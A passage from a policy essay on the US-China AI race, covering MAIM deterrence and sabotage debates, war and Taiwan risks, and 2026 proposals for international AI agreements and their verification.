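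The name MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it. Unlike MAD, which relies on retaliation, MAIM relies on attacking first, to stop a rival's AI project before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept this difference in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* and compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They see a bid for total dominance as the real aggression and sabotage as self-defence.

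In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney examine the conditions that make nuclear deterrence reliable and find most of them missing or doubtful in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja offer answers to most of these objections in their essay.

| What makes nuclear deterrence work | Wildeford and Delaney on AI | Hendrycks and Khoja on AI |
|---|---|---|
| A launch is an obvious red line | Progress is gradual, so it is unclear what should trigger an attack | Fully automated AI research can be a red line, and vague threats can also deter |
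| States can see an attack coming | Developers could hide or disperse their projects | Frontier data centres are huge, and most laboratories are easy to spy on |
| The victim knows who attacked | AI could disguise the attacker | The risk of sabotage deters even if nobody can trace it |
| Retaliation is almost certain to succeed | Sabotage may fail, and companies can rebuild | Sabotage imposes costs and slows a project even if it does not end it |
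| Nobody easily loses control of a nuclear weapon | People could lose control of AI | This gives even allies a reason to object to a reckless project |
| Both sides understand the situation | Governments do not yet think this way | Security agencies already understand what is at stake |

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, but a state must still know when to attack and be able to do enough damage.

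### Would a rival know when to attack?

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two possible mistakes. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and sabotage it. Or it might miss an important new model design and do nothing.

False alarms would be common if real bids for dominance were rare. Suppose 5 out of 100 large projects are real bids, and an intelligence agency correctly classifies 90% of the real bids and 90% of the other projects. It will raise about 14 alarms, of which nine or ten will be false.

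Chip counts alone can mislead an agency. Arnold notes that DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations, partly because better algorithms had made up for fewer chips. Brundage, however, thinks governments can make informed estimates of their rivals' compute. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American think tank IAPS, predicts that China will be able to track American projects because their security is weak. It also says that many influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. Chinese spies might therefore send accurate reports to leaders who see no reason to act on them.

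Hendrycks has proposed that the red line be a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing AI research without people. He and Khoja cite projections that such a fleet would need months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. Abecassis worries about "salami slicing", in which a developer automates its research a little at a time and no single step seems to justify an attack.

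A case at Anthropic supports Abecassis's argument. In the summer of 2026, even with the company's private figures, METR could not be sure whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for accelerated research. A foreign intelligence agency would have worse information and a far more dangerous decision to make.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They haven't specified how destructive, and nobody has taken down the country's power grid. But a national blackout would be obvious, while outsiders might not notice when an AI company's researchers stopped checking the machines' work. MIRI's critique favours a much earlier red line, such as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. That would be easier to monitor, but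 it would delay many useful kinds of AI.

### Could sabotage stop a project?

Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier AI is easy to disrupt. Its data centres cost billions of dollars and are hard to build underground because they give off so much heat. Powerful states could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Abecassis expects sabotage to cause delays rather than stop a project. A developer whose training run goes wrong can return to a saved copy. Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have. In the war games he describes, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects. This slowed both sides, but he had never seen an attack halt AI development.

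Briefly delaying the leader would not help a follower much. If China were seven months behind the United States and both advanced at the same pace, China would have to delay American companies by seven months just to catch up. If each side delayed the other by three months, the gap would not change.

An attack would also be very risky. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. China would have more targets to hit, because the United States has about seven times as much AI compute. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the US government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Chinese leaders might prefer risking American dominance to launching an attack.

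Developers can make sabotage harder by spreading out and protecting their data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy protection as a sign of hostile intent if the state also refused to negotiate or to let others see what it was doing. Rivals could then punish a state for sensible precautions. Anthropic has fixed thousands of security flaws, partly to protect its models from theft. This also makes it harder for China to monitor or interfere with the company, so better security could look like preparation for dominance.

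Mazarr, of RAND, proposes nearly the opposite of MAIM. Each government would promise not to attack the other's AI, and would disperse and protect its own so that an attack would probably fail. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small, uneven steps, none of which would let one country dominate. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want the United States to concentrate on resilience rather than on winning or restricting the race. Resilience seems safer than threatening data centres if progress is gradual. But if a project were about to lose control of its AI, good protection would make it harder for anyone else to intervene.

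### How likely is a war?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by the RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash, examines what might lead a state to attack. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, estimates that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's, so the United States could be the attacker if it got AGI first.

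Leaders' beliefs about AGI may matter more than its actual capabilities. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants discussed how the American government should respond to AGI. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to build it an advantage favoured more aggressive responses, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Exercises are weak evidence of how real governments would behave, but the race argument encourages officials to believe in this advantage.

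In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI probably could not disarm a nuclear-armed state. It would have to plan an extremely complex attack that nobody could test in advance. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from networks, or smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities beforehand. Rendall and colleagues reply that people are poorly placed to say what a superintelligence could not do. But that uncertainty should worry an attacker too, because it would risk losing its own cities if its AI were wrong.

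Some defenders of racing think a clear lead would make conflict less likely, because a follower with no chance of catching up has less reason to gamble and a leader that feels safe can be patient. But a large gap would also make the follower feel threatened. A reply to Wildeford and Delaney in defence of MAIM argues that if both sides were confident the gap would stay small, neither would have much reason for sabotage. A clear lead might therefore reduce the temptation to cut corners but increase the temptation to attack, especially if the lead were growing quickly.

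Sarah Kreps also defends speed, but for a different reason. She thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when states cannot judge each other's abilities or intentions, and that moving quickly would shorten it. She also thinks AGI could then help leaders foresee how a crisis might escalate. But her argument depends on governments being able to observe signs of progress, such as benchmark results and the scale of training. In 2026 companies and governments have been hiding more of this information about the most advanced models.

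### What could the winner do?

The simplest of the three risks in the triple-risk paper is being overtaken. At most one side can win, and it may not be the United States.

The winner of the race might dominate the loser. Aschenbrenner fears that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, and Rendall and colleagues consider this fear reasonable because superintelligence could greatly help a government coerce and manipulate people. But an American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator take power in the United States. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race defeats its own purpose, citing damage to liberal democracy as one reason. They accept the racers' assumption that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, but argue that if this is true, the race is extremely dangerous.

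Fearon doubts that AGI would bring almost unlimited power. If it did, he thinks racing for it would make little sense, because people could not safely trust even their own government with that power.

No country has used AI to dominate another, so the danger of domination is still an inference. The nearest evidence is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which is much smaller in scale. It gives mixed evidence about how far democracies can be trusted. In response to fears of an American monopoly, Amodei argues that democracies are still much safer owners of AGI than autocracies.

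Another reply is that no bloc needs to win, because if the United States, China and perhaps Europe all had strong AI, each could resist the others, and smaller countries could choose between them. Hendrycks and Khoja want sabotage to preserve this kind of balance. Wildeford and Delaney think small leads, stolen models and nuclear weapons might preserve it anyway. They also see a disadvantage for Americans, who would give up the chance to use AI to make the world more democratic.

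A balance between states would not protect their citizens, though, because two AI powers could each spy on their own people and leave the other alone. Extra projects also raise the risk of losing control. In the earlier example, avoiding a monopoly by replacing one global project with two independent ones raised that risk from 10% to 19%. People who mainly fear dictatorship therefore have reason to want several projects, while people who mainly fear misalignment have reason to want very few.

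### Common defences and Taiwan

Some harms would cross borders even if nobody lost control of AI or started a war. Fearon expects AGI's worst effects on security to come from small groups and individuals who use it to make weapons, including biological ones. An engineered disease could reach both China and the United States, regardless of which bloc's model helped design it. He thinks the two countries could have a common interest in preventing this, although AI's many legitimate uses would make prevention very hard.

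Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience and risk management should be central to a competitive national AI strategy. Preparing for accidents is harder when each bloc learns only from its own accidents. If a Chinese AI agent caused power cuts in Brazil, for example, an American company selling a similar agent would want to know within hours. Separate reporting systems make it less likely that the company would find out that quickly, and the warning mechanism planned by Washington and Beijing was not yet working in mid-November. This danger, too, is mostly an inference, as no known AI disaster has resulted from one bloc hiding a fault from the other.

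Brundage expects separate chip industries to weaken shared defences too. A device that monitors how a data centre uses Nvidia's chips might not work with Huawei's, and countries that no longer need each other's technology have less reason to negotiate. He still thinks governments could track the most advanced chips, because the factories that make them are so expensive that they are rare and hard to hide. One advantage of separate industries is that an accident or hidden fault in one would not necessarily stop the other.

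For now, both blocs depend heavily on Taiwan, whose factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips. China claims the self-governing island, and the United States might defend it. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would worsen tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. A blockade of the island would also be one way to carry out the kind of sabotage MAIM describes, because it would cut off most of the chips American companies need. It would also do enormous damage to the rest of the world economy.

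American export controls could make a war over Taiwan more likely by giving China less to lose. If Chinese companies cannot buy Taiwan's best chips, destroying Taiwan's factories would hurt American companies more than Chinese ones. But China still gets much of its AI compute from American-designed chips that it buys legally, smuggles or rents, and most of those are made in Taiwan. A war would also be a poor way to overtake the United States quickly, since existing American data centres would keep running. These reasons for restraint will weaken as Huawei's chips improve and today's chips become outdated.

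The dispute over Taiwan is much older than the AI race, and there is no public evidence that Beijing plans to attack because of chips. Defenders of racing can argue that better American AI would make an invasion harder and so less tempting. But if Beijing expected the American advantage to keep growing, it would have a reason to attack sooner.

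## What agreements across blocs do AI leaders propose, and could they be enforced?

Washington and Beijing could reduce several of these dangers by agreeing, for example, to warn each other about accidents or to limit how far AI may build its own successors. Between July and September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each published a plan that included international rules. All three want the United States to set the terms, as Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* points out, but their plans treat China quite differently.

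### Altman's forum

In the Financial Times at the start of July, Altman proposed "a US-led international forum" that would set standards, analyse AI's abilities and risks, and supply the technology to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules" (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). Governments and independent experts would take part. Altman thought the forum could also guard against the commercial pressures that lead to unsafe racing.

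The reward for joining is access to the best American models, which is valuable only to the extent that they are better than what a country can get elsewhere. If the forum shut out Brazil, for example, Brazilian companies could still download a Chinese open-weight model about as good as the best American ones of a few months earlier. Access would be more valuable if the American lead grew, or if Beijing used its planned export controls to keep the best Chinese models in China.

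OpenAI also can't guarantee access on its own. In June the US government cut off all foreigners from Claude Fable 5, including citizens of allied countries. A government that accepted the forum's rules would want Washington to promise not to cut off access again.

Chesterman and Hall (2026), who both served on the UN's advisory body on AI, point out in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* that Altman's article did not mention the United Nations. They want an international agency that would support common safety tests and incident reports without licensing every model. They would let willing middle powers start it before the United States and China join. Such an agency could give smaller countries a say, but it could hardly limit frontier AI while the United States and China, which have most of the world's compute, stayed outside.

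### Hassabis's standards body and his CERN idea

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, proposes a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private, industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. The body would decide which models count as frontier models and test them for dangers such as help with cyberattacks. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Later, all frontier models, including foreign and open-weight ones, would have to pass the tests before anyone could deploy them in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

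Demis Hassabis wanted his proposed AI watchdog running by the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Three days after his essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*).

A Chinese company could therefore take part, but only by showing an unreleased model to a US body that works with US national security laboratories. Moonshot might decide that its American sales don't justify this disclosure, or the Chinese government might forbid it. The body could stop American cloud companies from offering an unapproved Kimi model, but it would struggle to stop individuals from downloading one.

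The international rules against money laundering are an encouraging precedent for enforcing an AI agreement across blocs. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) describes how the G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to write those rules. Countries that ignore them risk being blacklisted, which makes foreign banks wary of them. China joined in 2007, so a club that begins in one bloc can later include the other. However, a blacklist would probably put less pressure on Chinese AI companies, because they need American customers less than Chinese banks need foreign banks.

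Hassabis had earlier suggested an international research centre for AGI modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, with a separate body to watch for unsafe projects elsewhere. If researchers from both blocs took the last steps to AGI together, neither side would have to fear that the other would finish first. But CERN's discoveries have little immediate military or commercial value, so its members lose little by publishing them. An AGI centre would require both governments to share what they are now trying hardest to protect. In his 2026 essay, Hassabis calls for shared international standards but does not repeat the proposal for a centre.

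### Amodei's third step

Amodei's September plan calls for evaluators inside companies, then coordination among democracies, and finally for democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". The New Indian Express reports that he sees four levels of ambition, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, with a speed limit on recursive self-improvement as the third.

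In November Amodei described the same step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", which means China would help make the rules while still being denied the chips.

| Proposal | Who is inside | Who sets the rules | What happens to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's forum | Countries and companies that accept its standards | A US-led body of governments and experts | They miss out on access to frontier models |
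| Hassabis's standards body | Frontier developers from any country | An American body, funded mostly by industry | They eventually cannot deploy frontier models in the United States |
| Hassabis's CERN idea | Countries that pool their research | The members | A separate body watches for unsafe projects |
| Amodei's third step | Democracies and authoritarian states, above all China | Governments, by negotiation | China stays under export controls even if it takes part |
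| China's WAICO | States that sign its agreement | The members, from a base in Shanghai | The agreement has no known duty to withhold technology from them |

Altman and Hassabis would organise the American bloc first and let others join later. Amodei's third step would connect the blocs directly, but he expects it to be harder than his other steps, and he wants the democracies to stay ahead throughout. The CERN idea would have done the most to join the blocs if China had been a member, but it is also the furthest from anything the American or Chinese government has agreed to discuss.

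### What China offers

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO, China's international AI organisation, in July 2025. President Xi promoted it that autumn at an Asia-Pacific summit where the United States skipped the leaders' meetings. Tanner and colleagues report that China presents itself as a partner that helps other countries build their own AI. At the 2026 Shanghai conference, China's planning agency released a cooperation plan covering computing, open models and security.

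Help with building AI capacity appeals to many governments. When the UN consulted widely before its Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to put it first, while most other groups put safety first. A minister in Ethiopia may care more about training engineers than about limiting how fast laboratories in California develop AI. But WAICO sets no known limit on how fast Chinese companies may develop AI.

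Each side has much the same objection to the other's forum. Beijing sees American plans as an attempt to shut it out of decisions, and a "US-led" body would put a rival in charge of judging Chinese models. American officials can make the same objection to an organisation based in Shanghai, with Russia among its founders and no G7 members. Washington would not let OpenAI send unreleased models to Shanghai for testing, so it can hardly expect Beijing to let Chinese developers send theirs to the United States. The UN is the obvious neutral venue, but the Trump administration has warned it against building new international structures.

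### What can inspectors count?

Rivals that make an agreement need ways to verify that the other is keeping it, and large physical things are the easiest to inspect. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of a research group estimate that training a model well beyond today's best would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. The most advanced chips depend on machines that only ASML makes. Each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes to ship, and its mirrors come from a single German company, so hiding one would be difficult.

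Outsiders can also learn about large data centres without visiting them. Epoch AI's figures for Huawei's site at Horinger, for example, draw on satellite images and public documents. But power use alone can be a misleading guide to computing capacity. Horinger's chips do much less work per watt than the best American ones, so inspectors would also need to know which chips a site contained.

They would also need a starting count of chips. The highest and lowest estimates of the computing power smuggled into China through 2025 differ by more than a million H100-equivalents, which is more than a secret project might need. A treaty would therefore have to begin with each side declaring its chips, and Chinese companies would have to admit to owning some that American law forbade them to buy.

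| What an agreement might limit | How to check it | What exists now | How a country might cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production of chips | Inspect factories and count chipmaking machines | Company and customs records, but no international inspectors | Use hidden stockpiles |
| Large data centres | Satellite images, power use and site visits | Images and estimates from outside | Spread chips over many sites |
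| Training of new models | Logs, inspectors and hardware that records a chip's work | Company logs; much of the rest is still research | Pass training off as service to customers |
| AI's use in research | Evaluators inside the company | Evaluators with limited access at Anthropic and OpenAI | Label the work as something else |
| Better algorithms | Interviews and whistleblowers | Very little | Keep the idea secret |

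### What is hard to see

According to The New Indian Express, a data centre training an AI model's successor looks exactly the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. The two kinds of work have also become more alike, because much of a modern model's training consists of attempting problems and learning from the results, which uses chips in a similar way to answering customers.

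A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be even harder to check, because an AI agent that writes training code looks much like one that writes an accounting program. METR struggled to measure Anthropic's acceleration even with the company's private data. To enforce the limit, American and Chinese officials would have to measure acceleration in each other's companies.

Evaluators could learn more with inside access, but a Chinese evaluator at Anthropic or an American one at Alibaba would look like a spy to the host government. Researchers are therefore working on ways to prove claims about a model without revealing it. For example, a company could keep a sealed record of a training run, and inspectors could repeat randomly chosen parts of the run on a trusted computer to check that the results match. This would catch a false record but not a second training run on undeclared chips,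 so the method also depends on the chip count.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants the US government to use its talks with China to prepare verification measures now, and wants other countries' AI institutes to build the technical capacity. Preparing early makes sense even for people who oppose a slowdown, because governments cannot develop these tools during a crisis.

The plan described in Mint, a "hardwired pause", is meant to avoid most of these problems. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones. As the old chips disappeared, training a new frontier model would become impractical, but hospitals and offices could keep using AI. The researchers think the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

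That condition matters because, if better methods halved the number of chips needed every year, a project that takes 300,000 chips today would need about 9,400 in five years and about 300 in ten. Existing models could also keep finding better methods during the pause, for use when it ended. Beijing has spent hundreds of billions of yuan on its chip industry so as not to depend on foreigners, and it would have to redirect that industry. The hardwired pause would be easier to verify than a speed limit, but it would probably be much harder to negotiate.

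### How far does the nuclear comparison go?

Altman takes the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, as one of his models for international oversight of AI. Its inspectors measure uranium and plutonium, seal containers and install cameras to detect missing material. A bomb needs kilograms of that material, which is slow and expensive to make. But a thief could copy an AI system's weights onto hard drives and then make unlimited further copies, and nothing would go missing because the original would still be in place.

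The IAEA also did nothing to cap the American and Soviet arsenals. It mainly checks that other countries do not turn civilian nuclear technology into weapons, and in return they can get help using it peacefully. Altman's forum offers a similar bargain, so it might stop a smaller country from building dangerous AI while the United States and China kept racing.

Amodei's model for a speed limit is the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which produced the first limits on American and Soviet missiles in 1972. Each side could count the other's launch sites from space. But the 1972 agreement didn't limit the number of warheads on each missile, and both sides added more. A cap on chips would leave a similar gap, because better algorithms get more out of each chip.

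The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 could be a model for a more modest agreement. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but allowed underground tests, which they could not. A similar AI treaty would cover chip factories and giant data centres but not algorithms. It would leave a lot uncovered, but each side could tell whether the other was complying.

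The lowest level of Amodei's ladder, a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, has a worse precedent. The 1972 convention against biological weapons has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it on a huge scale. Amodei's ban could be a little easier to enforce, because American testers can download a Chinese open-weight model and check whether it helps with a pathogen, though they could not test an unreleased military model.

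AI is also harder to control than nuclear weapons because private companies build it, they earn money from it every day, and the same model can serve a bank or an army. In their collection on the AGI race, Kreps and colleagues call traditional arms control ill-suited to AGI and suggest new forms of governance, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. One expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) said that slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. AI is easier to control in one respect, because the most advanced chips depend on fewer suppliers than uranium does.

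### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

The US and China reached their first substantial understanding in November 2024, when they agreed not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. By September 2026 the US Treasury was leading talks on financial stability and criminals' use of AI, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged officials to also use that month's dialogue to define the most urgent dangers and share safety research.

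The Washington summit later that month produced the plan for a channel on AI incidents, but the channel was still not working in mid-November. CBS News reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in AI's military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The Chinese account was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as reporting Xi's wish to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

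If Bessent's version is right, the promise goes well beyond nuclear weapons. But "major" has no published definition, and neither side can see whether an officer in the other's army makes a decision or just approves what a machine recommends. The promise is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's decision to exclude Anthropic from its contracts after the company refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare.

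The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would also set up "joint guardrails" on AI. "Problem is, it may be too super," he said of the technology. The announcement was a real change for Trump, who had rejected a slowdown two months earlier. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. By early December, the plan was still only an intention to agree.

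### The Paris Call and the UN's deadline

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting in Paris of about 50 participants, some by video, including the leaders of Britain, Canada and Japan. Altman, Amodei and Mensch took part. The meeting ended with a declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which states that no country, company or organisation can manage the risks alone.

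ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) lists the commitments. Governments, developers and researchers would create a common way to evaluate frontier models, with special attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and publish the non-sensitive results. Developers promised to let qualified outsiders test their models and to build in ways to shut them down. Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who pays when AI causes large-scale harm, including harm across borders.

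Six countries and ten companies signed Macron's Paris Call. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google or Meta. Neither the United States nor China signed, although Bessent had attended. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA considered the text weak. It has no deadlines and no common limit on risk, and it requires outside testing only "where appropriate".

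Since each signatory can decide what is appropriate, the Paris Call is closer to a list of good practices than to a treaty. It could still be useful, because if OpenAI and Anthropic report incidents in the same format, a later agreement could build on that format. But the Call does little about the race between the blocs while both main rivals stay out.

Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked every member state to help write "a globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework" within a year, backed by independent oversight (Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). He suggested that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). He also wanted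 countries to be more open about near misses. Participants also asked for shared regional pools of AI chips so that poorer countries could use AI (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)).

Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will inherit the deadline. The UN's Global Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The experts Tanner and colleagues convened in July doubted that the UN could achieve much unless Washington and Beijing first cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond when an open-weight model causes an incident. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes a larger role for the UN, including a special process on verification and a body that could restrict the most dangerous systems. Both governments would have to accept that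 body's authority over their own companies, and neither has shown any wish to.

### Should leverage or trust come first?

Lorenzo Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, thinks Amodei undermines his own plan by calling China "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, he doubts that China will negotiate after such descriptions. He cites research that found people less willing to cooperate with an adversary against a common threat after hearing the adversary described negatively. He would instead talk about what both sides could lose. The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that Amodei ignores the security dilemma, in which each country's defensive steps look aggressive to the other and provoke a response.

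The events of autumn 2026 only partly support this. Chinese state media attacked Amodei's essay, but Xi agreed to the incident channel two weeks after it appeared, so the essay evidently did not stop the talks. The two presidents' tone may have mattered more. CBS News noted Trump's "unusual warmth" towards Xi in Washington.

The opposing view is that China will agree only if refusing would harm it. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that Beijing will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so Washington must be prepared to threaten "throttling", or holding China back, to encourage a mutual deal. China could respond with its own threats, since it has already shown that it can cut off minerals the United States needs.

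A threat also works only if it ends when the other side complies. Amodei wants to keep the export controls while negotiating and has not offered to lift them in return for a slowdown. The controls may slow China down, but they give it little reason to sign an agreement. Offering to relax some of them in exchange for inspections would give China more reason to sign, though it would shrink the lead Amodei wants to protect.

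The New Indian Express describes a model from KU Leuven university and the Future of Life Institute in which the leader in an AI race would pause, but the follower would use the pause to overtake it. The follower stops racing when it comes to expect a worse catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. If the model is right, sharing evidence about dangerous incidents might help an agreement more than tighter chip controls would. But the follower has to believe the evidence, and Chinese officials have reason to doubt warnings from companies that want to stay ahead of China.

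Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Each government would hold back because it could see the other doing the same. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that the United States could regulate its own companies and probably stay ahead, so it need not wait for a pact before acting. But American regulation would not make Chinese laboratories safer, so the United States would still need China's agreement for that.
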